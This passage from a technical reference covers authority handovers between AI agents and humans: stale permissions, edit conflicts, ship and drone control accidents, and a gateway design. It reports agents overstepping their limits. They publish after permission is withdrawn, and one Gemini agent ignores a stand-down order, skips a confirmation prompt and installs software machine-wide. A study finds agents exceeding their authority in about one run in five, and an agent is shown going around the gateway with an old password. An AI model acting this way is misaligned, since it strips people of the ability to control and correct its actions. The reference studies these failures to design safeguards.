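Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's service refused some of the runs. The first column is partly unfair to the models, since in many of those runs they could not have found out about the change. But in 14 of the 36, an ordinary read would have revealed it, and GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of these and Sonnet in 9. The three stronger models almost always obeyed a notice. Only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly checked the status tool on its own.

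A company should therefore notify the agent of changes instead of relying on it to check for them. The gateway should still check too, because a notice can arrive too late. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures after a notice was sent happened because the model had requested the change before the notice could reach it.

An agent can continue a job after a gateway blocks one of its actions. In a coding test, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission to publish to the live system without telling the agent. When the publishing service checked only that the code was unchanged, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to the live system in all 12 runs. When it also checked the permission, none of them could, and in 11 runs they published to a test system instead, as their instructions allowed.

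Ordinary benchmarks don't penalize agents for acting on outdated permissions or information. On three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the first change. Four of the models still made the change every time, and the benchmark's scorer gave them full marks. *Always-On Agents* identifies the same gap in tests of agents that remember earlier sessions. These tests count an action as correct if it completes the task, even if the information that justified it was out of date.

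### When a person and an agent edit the same file

A file can also change between the moment an agent reads it and the moment it saves.

- **11:00:00** The agent opens the file that sets how long the company keeps each kind of log. It begins rewriting the file to add a new service.
- **11:00:20** The engineer adds a line exempting order logs from deletion, and saves.
- **11:00:45** The agent saves its version, which it wrote from the 11:00:00 text. The engineer's line is gone.

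This is a *lost update*. Neither party sees an error, and that night's clean-up deletes the order logs.

Code editors have this problem in several forms. In Google's Antigravity, the editor's autosave can write an empty file just before the agent writes its text. The agent then finds that the file already exists and skips the rest of its work, so the text is lost. One VS Code user reported that the Copilot agent applied edits from earlier in a conversation, even though later edits had replaced them. Another asked for a strict mode to stop simultaneous edits from corrupting files. The developers of the Zed editor have had to decide what an agent should do with a file that contains a person's unsaved changes.

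One remedy is to *lock* the file. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) borrows a version of this from computer processors, whose cores each keep copies of the same memory. To edit a shared file, an agent asks a central service for exclusive ownership. The service marks everyone else's copy invalid, and the agent commits its change under a higher version number. The others must fetch the new version before they use the file again. The method was designed mainly to save money by not resending unchanged files to every agent, and it cut that traffic by 84–95% in simulations.

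Parakhin's lock expires like a lease, by default after 30 seconds. On slow cloud machines, a model's response could take more than 20 seconds, so the lock sometimes expired before the agent finished, and the service discarded a valid edit. Expiring locks suit people even less, because an engineer may leave a file open over lunch.

Parakhin also reports that an automated check of the protocol with three agents found that no two agents write at once and that none works from an old copy for more than a set number of steps. The first result looks sound, but the second is doubtful because the published rules let an agent reread its copy indefinitely. With the limit set at three, a fifth read in a row would break that limit.

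*Separate copies* avoid waiting. In L3M, each agent works on its own branch, a parallel version of the files, and someone combines the branches later. Nobody's work is lost, but conflicts are found later, and some are never found. For example, two database migrations both numbered 267 will combine without an error if their filenames differ. Separate copies also don't prevent conflicts over things that exist only once, such as the live database.

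A *version check* applies the approval rule to files. The agent's save goes through only if the file is still the version the agent read. At 11:00:45 the save would fail, and the agent would have to read the engineer's line and redo its edit. The check adds little overhead and needs no lock, but the slower writer's saves can keep failing. If the engineer's editor saves changes every ten seconds and the agent needs 25 seconds to write, the agent may not be able to save until the engineer stops typing.

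*Merging* keeps both sets of changes. With a conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, software records each edit as a small operation, such as inserting a word at a given position, and everyone who receives the same operations ends up with the same text. The agent submits individual edits, as the human participants do, instead of replacing the whole file. At 11:00:45 the file would contain both the new service and the engineer's exemption.

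But a merge can produce text that nobody wanted. Suppose a file sets the company's log retention to 30 days, and the engineer changes "30" to "90" while the agent changes it to "60". The merge removes the "30" and keeps both insertions, so the company now keeps its logs for 9060 days. Merging works well for documents that people will read before anyone acts on them, but a version check is safer for settings that software applies automatically, because it makes one party look at the file again.

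### Rule files that no longer match the code

Instructions can also become outdated, because coding agents read a file of project rules at the start of each session and developers seldom update it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of these files had never changed after they were added.

One experiment tested what agents do with an outdated rules file, using 40 small Python projects in which the rules specified one convention and the existing code consistently used another. For example, the rules might say to report messages with the basic "print" command, while every module used a logging system. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, each added a feature to every project twice.

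The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file and the code in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs followed the file. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs it changed working code to fit the outdated rules, and in 17 of those this broke the project's original tests.

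Xu and Wu repeated the runs after adding one instruction to the user's own settings. It told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagreed, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%, the rewriting stopped, and every test passed.

They attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The rules arrive as an instruction and the code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to rank below instructions so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The added sentence makes "follow the code" an instruction too. The results fit this explanation, though the experiment didn't vary how the code reached the model.

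In every project, the file was the outdated source. A team that has just decided to switch to logging may well update the rules before the code, and the added sentence would then keep the agent on the old convention. The team would at least find out, because both agents reported conflicts in every run that included the sentence.

Xu and Wu suggest a better division to model developers, between rules and descriptions. "Never delete order logs during a legal hold" is a rule, and the operations agent should follow it until someone with authority changes it. "db-3 is a replica" is a description, and the agent should check it against the database each time. The company can keep such descriptions out of the rule file.

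### An order the agent acknowledged and then ignored

A model can stop following an instruction that is still current. This happened when the order to wait disappeared from the OpenClaw agent's shortened conversation, but it can also happen when the text remains. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs an incident at a university lab that used six agents. The main one, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, had recommended installing a developer tool immediately. An oversight agent objected, and the researcher in charge agreed. The oversight agent then told the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the order.

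Six hours later the researcher forwarded a social media thread about the tool for discussion. The agent began presenting the tool as the answer to a configuration problem. The researcher wrote "continué" (roughly "go on"), and the agent replied that it would install the tool "with your approval" and started at once. When a confirmation prompt stopped the first attempt, the agent ran the command again with an option that skips such prompts. The command installed 107 components and overwrote the list of the agent's own 17 skills. The agent then installed another package for the whole machine and tried an administrator command, which failed for lack of permission. Twelve minutes in, the researcher noticed and told the agent to stop, and it did.

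The oversight agent found the machine-wide package about 18 hours later. Only a fuller review, days after the incident, found the 107 components and the damaged list.

Cuadros and Maiga suggest that the thread strengthened a general instruction to be resourceful before asking, until it outweighed the specific order to stand down. They offer this as a hypothesis because they can't separate the thread's influence from that of the agent's earlier enthusiasm or the ambiguous "continué" in a single incident. The stand-down order existed only as a message, and nothing checked the agent's commands against it. Whatever the cause, a gateway could have stored the order and blocked the installation until the researcher gave an approval that named the tool, which "continué" did not.

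### Exceeding authority in one run out of five

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents exceed their authority when only their instructions hold them back. The researchers started with 44 real cases of agents doing so and expanded them into 286 tasks. In one, the user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posted the user's sensitive code there under the user's name. Some tasks included an outdated instruction that still seemed to apply. The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent toolkits, for a total of 6,864 runs.

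The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's toolkit, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 at high effort in the same toolkit. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures such as vague wording or an inconvenient procedure led agents to exceed their authority more often than planted malicious instructions did (23.5% versus 17.6%).

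The 19.2% rate applies to tasks that the researchers built around a known temptation, deliberately leaving the forbidden action possible, so it doesn't measure everyday work. It may be too low even for these tasks, because the researchers counted only the violations they had listed in advance. Even in the best result, the agent overstepped in one tempting situation out of ten, which is too often for a company to rely on the prompt alone without a gateway that blocks forbidden actions.

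Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't ask. Asking may not have caused the difference, since more careful agents could be both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it made contact only after the first unauthorized action. The simulated user answered immediately, but an engineer might take an hour, and db-3 could have become the primary by then.

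## Handing control between people and machines

An engineer who takes over a whole job from software needs to know much more than one who approves a single deletion, which requires knowing about only one server. The engineer taking over has to learn what is running, what has finished and which settings are in force, and may have to do so in the middle of the night. This is harder than changing the name in the authority record.

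### A handover step by step

Suppose the scheduling agent controls a nightly job in which the operations agent copies old orders to an archive server and then deletes the originals, one batch at a time. At 03:00 the archive server starts reporting errors, and the scheduling agent asks the on-call engineer to take over.

| Step | What happens | If a message is lost or a party fails |
|---|---|---|
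| 1. Request | The scheduling agent asks the gateway to pass the job to the engineer | Nothing has changed, so it sends the same request again |
| 2. Readiness check | The gateway asks whether the engineer is at a console and can take the job | The scheduling agent keeps the job while the gateway tries the next person on the rota |
| 3. Halt | The gateway accepts no new batches | The halt holds even if the operations agent never hears of it. If the handover stalls, a timer lifts the halt or sends the job to its safe state |
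| 4. Work in progress | The gateway waits for the current batch, up to a time limit | It lists any batch without a reply as "unknown" |
| 5. Transfer of state | The gateway sends that list, the job's position, its settings and any stop orders in force | The engineer's console asks again and can't accept an incomplete copy |
| 6. Acceptance | The engineer accepts the job in the state shown | Without an acceptance, the scheduling agent is still the controller |
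| 7. Authority record | One transaction names the engineer and raises the epoch | After a crash, the change has either happened completely or not at all |
| 8. Confirmation | The gateway tells both parties | Either party can read the record |

If the gateway sent the state before halting new batches, the engineer would accept an outdated description. The acceptance should also name the version of the state the engineer saw, as an approval does.

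The engineer's laptop could fail just after step 7, leaving the engineer in control but unable to act. The lease limits how long that lasts. The gateway should also keep the halt in place until the engineer lifts it, or the operations agent could resume deleting orders with nobody watching.

The same steps work when the engineer hands the job back, except that the readiness check has to suit software. A language model's confirmation that it understands the situation may well be wrong, so it is safer to have the agent return the batch number, settings and stop orders it is working from, and let the gateway compare them with its own copy.

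Some work can't stop, such as steering a ship or limiting the load on an overloaded database. For such work, step 3 means holding the last setting until the new controller changes it.

### The two generals problem

More confirmations after step 8 would never make both sides certain that the handover had succeeded. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber described this limit in 1975, and Jim Gray made it famous in 1978 with a story about two generals whose armies are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone, but the enemy may capture any messenger sent between them.

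The first general sends "attack at dawn" but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived. The second general replies but doesn't know whether the reply arrived. If the first general confirms the reply, the first general doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived.

The proof that no cleverer exchange can work is short:

1. Suppose a procedure with a finite number of messages guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, and that it sometimes leads to an attack.
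2. Of all the runs that end in an attack, take the one in which the fewest messages get through.
3. Now suppose the enemy captures the last of those messengers and any who follow. The sender sees exactly what it saw before, so it still attacks.
4. The other general must therefore attack too. But this run has one fewer delivered message than the supposed minimum, which is a contradiction.

The only escape is a run in which no message arrives and both attack anyway, which means that they would attack without any communication.

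A handover is easier than the generals' problem, in which both generals have to act together. The two controllers only have to avoid acting at the same time, and a gap between them is often tolerable. The old controller can therefore give up authority before the new one takes it. If the message announcing this is lost, nobody is in control for a while, but this is usually safer than having two controllers at once.

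The authority record also determines who has control, whether or not both parties know. If the confirmation in step 8 never reaches the scheduling agent, the gateway still refuses the agent's commands. Each party may still be unsure what the other knows, but sending several copies of a message can make that doubt small. If one message in ten is lost, independently of the others, all five copies of a message will be lost once in 100,000 attempts. The parties also need a deadline, because a cut cable would lose all five.

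### Who has control when a handover stalls

When the deadline passes, either the old holder keeps control or nobody has it. The choice depends on whether more harm would come from the old holder continuing or from the job going unattended:

| Case | Safer default |
|---|---|
| A routine shift change, and the next engineer doesn't answer | The old holder keeps control |
| The engineer is taking over because the agent is deleting the wrong orders | Nobody has control, and deletions stop |
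| Someone may have stolen the current holder's account | Nobody has control |
| The holder has vanished, and its lease is still running | The holder keeps control until the lease expires, then nobody has it |
| A program is limiting the load on a struggling database | The old holder keeps control, or the last limit stays in force |

A default can also change partway through a handover. United Nations Regulation No. 157 covers cars that steer themselves within a motorway lane. When such a car signals the driver to take over, it normally keeps driving while it waits. If the driver hasn't responded after at least ten seconds, the car begins to stop, keeping control only until it reaches a safe state.

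For the archive job, the scheduling agent can keep control while the gateway tries to reach an engineer, but the deletions should stop as soon as the archive reports errors. Copying orders twice wastes some disk space, but deleting an order that never reached the archive could lose it permanently.

### The USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was entering the crowded Singapore Strait. The captain noticed that the helmsman, the sailor at the wheel, was struggling to steer and control the speed at the same time, and ordered a second sailor at the next station, the lee helm, to take over the speed. The steering went to the lee helm as well, and nobody noticed. The timeline in the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* covers what followed:

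- **05:20:39** The lee helm takes control of steering. The rudder moves to the center, although the helmsman has been holding it one to four degrees to the right against the current. The ship begins to turn left.
- **05:21** The helmsman reports a loss of steering.
- **05:22:07** After an order to slow down, the left propeller slows but the right one doesn't, so the ship turns left faster.
- **05:23:01** Sailors at an emergency station in the stern take control of steering.
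- **05:23:16** The helm takes it back.
- **05:23:24** The lee helmsman matches the two propellers.
- **05:23:27** The stern station takes control again and steers right.
- **05:23:58** The tanker Alnic MC strikes the ship.

The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that steering had been available throughout. According to its report, *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), a sailor had unintentionally transferred steering control while shifting control of the propellers. The ship's backup manual mode allowed this because it lacked a safeguard that the normal mode had.

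Miller, Rose and colleagues explained in ProPublica's investigation of the accident that, in normal mode, both stations have to press a button before steering moves between them. In backup mode, any other station can take control alone. This is useful in a battle, when the sailors on the bridge may be dead. The captain had instead chosen backup mode out of distrust for the new touch-screen system, which had issued 63 alerts that month, mostly about steering. Backup mode was simpler, and the captain trusted it more.

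The Diplomat's *US Navy Reports on Collisions in Pacific* (2017) explains that at each transfer the rudders moved to whatever angle was set at the new station. Transferring control to the stern station made things worse because its console was set to 33 degrees left and the sailor there took control without checking it.

A rule that only one party may hold authority would not have prevented this accident, because only one station controlled the steering at any moment. The lee helmsman had control of the rudder for more than two minutes without realizing it, while the helmsman next to them believed that the steering had failed. Both screens showed which station had control, but Miller and colleagues describe the indicator as a small box of green text, only slightly larger than ordinary print.

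The crew could also have restored steering to the helm by pressing an emergency button there. Pressing it at once would probably have avoided the collision, according to the NTSB findings reprinted by the boating magazine PassageMaker. But many of the crew thought the button sent control to the stern. When an officer ordered the stern to take over, someone on the bridge pressed the button to help, which took the steering away from the sailors at the stern who had just received it.

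Investigators and the Navy disagreed about how much to blame the equipment. The NTSB named the Navy's poor oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures, as the probable cause, but it also found that the touch-screen design made the errors more likely. A Navy spokesman told Miller and colleagues that the system had not played a major role. However, the Navy later warned every destroyer about accidental transfers and planned to install physical throttles and simpler screens, which suggests that the system did matter. Training had also failed, since the chief responsible for teaching the system had received at most an hour of instruction.

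### A fuel lever near Nogales

Eleven years earlier, a similar mismatch had brought down a drone. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B belonging to US Customs and Border Protection was patrolling the Mexican border at night. Its ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. A lever on each did different things depending on who was flying:

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console running the camera |
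|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Shuts off the fuel | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades to reduce drag | Closes the iris |

When the pilot's console froze, the pilot switched control to the camera console. The lever there was in the middle, a normal position for a camera, and the engine stopped. The pilot hadn't used the checklist, which required matching the two consoles' levers before switching. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) named this omission as part of the probable cause, along with the absence of a required instructor from the control room.

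The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but couldn't tell why. The second console's main flight display wasn't showing engine data, and every fault set off the same alarm tone. According to extracts from the NTSB's factual report in SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, a technician heard the tone and thought it meant the satellite link had failed. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine after a quick diagnosis.

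Instead, the pilot shut down the ground transmitter. This was reasonable, because the aircraft was programmed to climb and fly a fixed route if it lost contact, but it couldn't climb with its engine stopped. It also couldn't restart the engine automatically, because that required the satellite link, which it had shut down to save battery power. It glided into the ground within 100 yards of a house, injuring nobody.

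A safe state needs working equipment, and here the aircraft couldn't enter its safe state because of the same fault that made it necessary. The NTSB found other weaknesses in the lost-contact route. The route could pass over populated areas, and if contact never returned, the aircraft would fly until it ran out of fuel. Pilots also had to update the route's altitude during the flight, and at least one didn't know why this mattered.

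A very similar Coast Guard aircraft had already lost its engine in the same way in July 2004, though its crew restarted it. *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, by Carrigan, Long and colleagues, reports 16 console lockups in the five months before the crash. It also notes that most of the pilot's drone experience was on an older model, the Predator A, where the pilot's habit had been safe because the levers didn't have to match.

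### Matching the state before moving the authority

Both accidents happened because authority moved to a station whose settings differed from what the equipment was doing. Let *x* be the equipment's current setting and *u* the setting that the new station will command. Control engineers call a transfer *bumpless* if

u = x

at the moment control moves, so that nothing changes until the new controller changes it. When the McCain's stern station first took over, *x* was 0 degrees and *u* was 33 degrees left. At Nogales, *x* was "fuel open" and *u* was "fuel shut".

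Allowing even a small difference can be dangerous. A five-degree limit would have blocked the stern station's transfer but allowed the first transfer on the bridge, where the rudder moved by only one to four degrees. That was enough to start the turn, because the helmsman had been using those few degrees of rudder to hold the ship against the current.

Carrigan and colleagues recommend that the console warn the operator and refuse the transfer if the controls don't match. This would have saved the Predator, but a lockout can also trap a pilot at a dead console, so an emergency override may still be necessary. The check has to compare the new console with the aircraft itself, since a frozen console may show old readings. Software can often do better by loading *x* into the new station automatically. This is easy with a touch screen, but a physical lever needs a motor to move it.

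The operations agent's principals face the same problem with saved settings. Suppose the scheduling agent has cut the orders database's connection limit from 500 to 200 because the server is struggling. The engineer then takes over from a console that still has last week's limit of 500 saved and applies its settings on connecting. This restores the old limit, and the database fails. The console should load the current limit of 200 and keep it until the engineer changes it. A handover should also include prohibitions, because passing on the batch number without the lawyers' order to keep the logs is just as unsafe.

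A command that transfers control can also cause trouble if it means "switch to the other station", because its effect then depends on which station has control. The Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes a ship leaving port whose bridge wheel had no effect because steering was still at the stern station after the previous day's tests. The sailor in the stern, who already had control, used the switches to take it and instead gave it to the bridge. The crew needed up to 20 minutes to work out what had happened. A command that names its destination, such as "steering to the bridge", avoids this problem because it has the same result wherever control was before, even if someone gives it twice.

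People can also be wrong about who or what has control even if no equipment changes. In another case from the same collection, a relief helmsman assumed the autopilot was on when the ship was in hand steering. The ship wandered about 40 degrees off its track, towards a tug and its tow, before the navigator noticed. A simple routine guards against this. Massachusetts Maritime Academy's *Change-over from automatic pilot to hand steering and vice versa* has students repeat the order, switch modes, test that the ship responds and then announce that it is in hand steering. The test matters most because it shows whether the person who thinks they have control actually has it. The engineer could run a similar test by changing a harmless setting through the gateway and checking that the database reports the new value.

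### Rules for machines with several controls

Regulators have already settled some of these questions for physical machines. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires that when a machine has several control positions, using one must prevent the use of the others, except for stop controls, which must work from every position. A stop has priority over a start. Releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it. A lost connection must not create a hazard or prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command.

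The regulation covers machinery, not software that deletes orders, but its rules on stopping and restarting would also suit the agent's gateway. Its rule on control positions also excludes adding two people's inputs together, which is what Airbus sidesticks do.

SOLAS, the main international treaty on the safety of merchant ships, has more detailed rules for the remote control of propulsion. Only one location may control the engines at a time, and every location must show which one has control. Control may pass between the bridge and the engine room only by an action in the engine room or its control room, so the bridge can't take control of the engines from someone working beside them. Thrust must not change significantly during a transfer. If remote control fails, an alarm must sound, and the propellers should, where practicable, keep their speed and direction until someone takes over locally.

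These rules require an indicator and a bumpless transfer as well as exclusive control. They didn't bind the McCain, since they cover propulsion, not steering, and SOLAS exempts warships. An indicator helps only if people notice it, as the McCain case shows. A console could make a transfer much harder to miss by sounding an alert at both stations and requiring the new controller to acknowledge it.

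The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, an international safety standard for industrial robots, requires that when someone has put a robot under local control with a handheld device, no other source can start the robot or switch it out of local control. This protects the person closest to the danger. For example, a colleague at a distant computer can't take control from a technician who has an arm inside the machine.

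The robot standard lets nobody take control from the technician without consent, while the destroyer's backup mode lets any station take it from the helm. Each rule suits the failure its designers feared. For the operations agent, handovers should normally require consent, because most are routine. The service owner still needs a way to take over from an engineer who has collapsed or lost their connection, but this override should require a deliberate act, notify everyone and turn off automatically afterwards. The NTSB similarly recommended that the Navy use backup manual steering only in emergencies.

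None of these rules ensures that the new controller is fit to take over. US rules for offshore supply vessels go a little further. When a ship uses its autopilot in heavy traffic or poor visibility, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Use of auto-pilot* requires a competent person to be ready at all times to take the wheel, and an officer to make or supervise the changeover. This makes readiness someone's duty before anything goes wrong. On the McCain, the captain had delayed calling extra sailors to the bridge so that they could rest, but the NTSB found that the lee helmsman was acutely fatigued.

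### How long drivers need

The best measurements of how quickly people can take back control come from research on automated cars. In a typical experiment, a person sits in a driving simulator while the car drives itself. An alarm sounds, and researchers time how long the person takes to steer or brake. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Bo Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. People were slower if they had been holding a phone or looking at something else, and faster if the situation was urgent or they had already practiced a takeover.

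That average is a poor guide to how long a car should wait. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to resume control at 70 miles per hour when nothing was wrong. Without time pressure, the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The slowest drivers may have been in no hurry, so they may not have needed the full 26 seconds. But a deadline set at the average would pass before a large share of drivers had taken over, and those who take longest may be the ones who most need the time.

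Drivers also need time to regain steady control after they touch the wheel. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers in a simulator took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after the automation switched off. A system that measured only the first response would have classed them as ready more than half a minute too early. Drivers steered more steadily when the switch came at a regular, predictable time than when it came because they had looked away from the road. This favors planned handovers, such as a shift change at a fixed hour, over handing a job to whoever is awake.

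An engineer taking over the archive job can't check its state as easily as a driver can look up and see the road, because the information is spread over logs, settings and messages that the engineer has to find and read. But many database jobs can wait, unlike a car on a motorway, so the company should halt the job and give the engineer as long as it takes instead of copying the car's ten-second deadline.

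### Whether people understand what they take over

An engineer can answer an alert within seconds and still misunderstand the job. Psychologists call this the *out-of-the-loop* problem. People who supervise automation lose track of what it is doing, and their own skills may fade, so they perform worse when they have to take over.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Volunteers made navigation decisions with advice from an expert system, an early kind of AI program. When the system failed, those who had left the decisions to it understood the situation less well and took longer to decide on their own. Keeping people involved in the decisions reduced the loss of understanding. The researchers attributed this loss mainly to the shift from making decisions to watching them, which suggests that a better display would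 solve only part of the problem.

A newer experiment found a similar loss with code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, the developers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, which is the skill an engineer most needs when an agent's job fails at 03:00. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who only had it write the code, though they may have been more curious to begin with.

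Neither experiment had a person take over from an agent halfway through a job, so they don't show how long an engineer would need or how often the engineer would make mistakes. They give a reason to doubt a readiness check that consists only of "Are you ready?", because an engineer may sincerely say yes without being ready. A better check would consist of questions whose answers the gateway already has, such as which batch was the last to finish, whether any outcome is unknown and what the agent must not delete. Two or three questions would take less than a minute, and a wrong answer would show that the engineer needs to read the state again before accepting the job.

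If the operations agent writes the handover message, it may leave out the mistake that caused the handover, because it never recognized the mistake. The message should therefore start with the gateway's log of accepted, refused and unanswered actions, followed by the agent's explanation. At Nogales, the instructor came into the control room after the pilot's phone call, looked at the console and saw almost immediately that the levers were in the wrong place. A second engineer who hasn't read the agent's account may spot a wrong setting just as quickly.

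## Criteria for a sound transfer of authority, applied to a worked design

Each of the ten criteria below is a statement that a test could show to be false. For example, a company can test whether the gateway ever accepts commands from two people under one epoch. It can't test the claim that "the on-call engineer is in charge at night", because nothing in a log could contradict it. No standard or paper sets out these criteria together, so the list is this reference's own synthesis of the accidents, experiments and theory it covers.

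| Criterion | What would disprove it | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| **One controller.** At most one principal at a time can get commands for a resource accepted | The gateway accepts two principals' commands under one epoch | Two halves of a split record each put someone in control |
| **Outside record.** The authority record survives the loss of any party it governs | Restarting the agent changes who is in control | A restart erases a handover stored only in the agent's conversation |
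| **Expiry into a safe state.** Without renewal, authority ends by a stated time and the job reaches its chosen safe state | An action starts after the deadline, or the job stops halfway | An agent halts mid-move and leaves the store unable to take orders |
| **Epoch check at the effect boundary.** The system that carries out commands refuses old epochs | A replaced controller's command takes effect after the handover | The night engineer's late order sends customers to a half-built server |
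| **Open stop, fresh restart.** Any authorized party can stop a job, and only a new grant restarts it | The gateway refuses a valid stop, or an automatic retry resumes the job | The scheduling agent restarts a purge that the service owner has stopped |
| **Work in progress accounted for.** At a handover or stop, every action already sent is finished, fenced off or listed as unknown | An effect appears later that was on no list | Emails go out after the agent reports that it has stopped |
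| **Bound approvals.** An approval covers one exact action, once, on the state the person saw | A changed command, a changed target or a second use gets through | The agent deletes a replica that has become the main server |
| **Ready receiver.** Authority moves only to a party that has accepted it and has the current state | Settings jump at the transfer, or the new controller can't say what is running | A destroyer's crew has working steering and doesn't know where |
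| **Fixed precedence.** A rule written beforehand settles each conflict, and both senders hear of it | The same conflict ends differently on another run, or one sender hears only "success" | An airliner's crew follows the controller while the other crew follows its instruments |
| **Independent checker.** No party controls the check on its own actions | The agent gets a forbidden action through without anyone else's help | The agent finds an old password and goes around the gateway |

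Meeting all ten doesn't make a command wise. An engineer can accept a handover properly and then order the wrong deletion.

A small test by Zhu and Wang shows why the epoch check belongs where the action takes effect. They scheduled an action, shut down the authority behind it in one of three ways, and then let the action arrive. When the software only acknowledged a cancellation, the action still took effect in both runs. It also took effect in the one run that only retired the old epoch in the central record. When the receiving system also refused the old epoch, it rejected the action in both runs. The five local runs don't measure how often late actions occur.

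### A design for the orders database

The following design would meet the criteria, provided that the company has closed every route around the gateway:

- Three servers in separate data centers hold the authority record. Any change needs two of them.
- The gateway has the only credentials for the database and the mail company. The database also stores the current epoch and compares it with each command in the same transaction as the write.
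- The controller holds a 60-second lease, which its software renews every 15 seconds. A human controller must also confirm every 30 minutes.
- The database cancels any statement that runs for more than 30 seconds. The gateway refuses a statement that could outlast the lease.
- If a controller disappears, the record names nobody else until 62 seconds after the last renewal, which allows for clocks that are off by 1%. A controller who is still reachable can hand over sooner.
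- When the lease expires, the agent deletes nothing more, the store keeps taking orders and the gateway pages the on-call engineer.
- A legal hold outranks every order to delete. In other conflicts the controller's command stands, and the gateway reports the conflict to both senders.

The gateway also applies the rules already described for approvals, stops and handovers.

The time limits are compatible. A controller that renews on schedule always has at least 45 seconds left, so a 30-second statement has time to finish. After one lost renewal, there is still just enough time. After two consecutive lost renewals, the gateway holds new statements of that length until a renewal succeeds.

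### One night under the design

- **02:09:50** The scheduling agent controls the database under epoch 23. The operations agent is copying old orders to an archive server and deleting the originals in batches. The scheduling agent renews its lease, which now runs until 02:10:50.
- **02:10:00** A network fault cuts off the scheduling agent and one record server from everything else.
- **02:10:12** The gateway accepts the deletion of batch seven, which takes eight seconds.
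- **02:10:19** The operations agent prepares the deletion of batch eight, but its machine freezes before sending it.
- **02:10:50** The lease expires, and the gateway pages the engineer.
- **02:14:00** The engineer reads the job's state, answers two questions about it and accepts control. The two connected record servers store epoch 24. The gateway and the database install it before the engineer can give any orders.
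- **02:15:00** The engineer finds that the archive's copy of batch eight is damaged.
- **02:16:30** The frozen machine resumes and sends the deletion of batch eight under epoch 23. The gateway refuses it.
- **02:20:00** The network recovers. An order to begin batch nine, which the scheduling agent sent at 02:10:05, finally arrives. The operations agent passes it on with epoch 23, and the gateway refuses that too.
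- **02:30:00** The engineer has the agent email 300 customers about missing order history, in six batches of 50.
- **02:30:40** The service owner sees the wrong customers on the list and presses stop. The gateway reports two batches sent, one without a reply and three blocked.
- **02:31:05** The mail company confirms the third batch, and the gateway changes its status from "unknown" to "sent".
- **02:40:00** The engineer corrects the list and the service owner approves that exact version. The record lifts the 02:30:40 stop and issues a new grant under epoch 25. The remaining emails go out.

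The refusal at 02:16:30 saved the only good copy of batch eight. The design did not protect the 150 customers who received an email before the corrected list existed. The engineer was the rightful controller and gave a bad order, so the stop could only limit the damage.

If the fault had instead separated the gateway from two record servers, nobody could have taken over. The last lease would have run out within a minute, and the agent would have stayed in its safe state until the network recovered.

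### Who could delete the orders anyway

The timeline assumes that nobody can delete orders without the gateway's consent. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, offer a way to check such an assumption. The analyst picks one action and lists every route by which it could happen, including software updates, password recovery and maintenance modes. For each route *w*, the analyst then writes down Req(*w*), the set of *trust domains* that have to cooperate. A trust domain is everything under shared control, so three approvers whose accounts one administrator can reset count as one. A group X can cause the action if

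Req(w) ⊆ X for at least one route w

and the result to look at is the list of smallest such groups.

The worked example is an appliance that signs documents. Normally one domain issues the command and another, which controls the checking point and the signer, accepts it. But the administrators can install maintenance firmware that signs without the check. The smallest groups that can get a document signed are therefore the two ordinary domains together, or the administrators alone.

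For deleting orders, the company's list might look like this:

| Route | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion with approval | Operations agent, engineer, gateway team |
| An update that removes the gateway's check | Gateway team |
| An old administrator password in a script | Operations agent |

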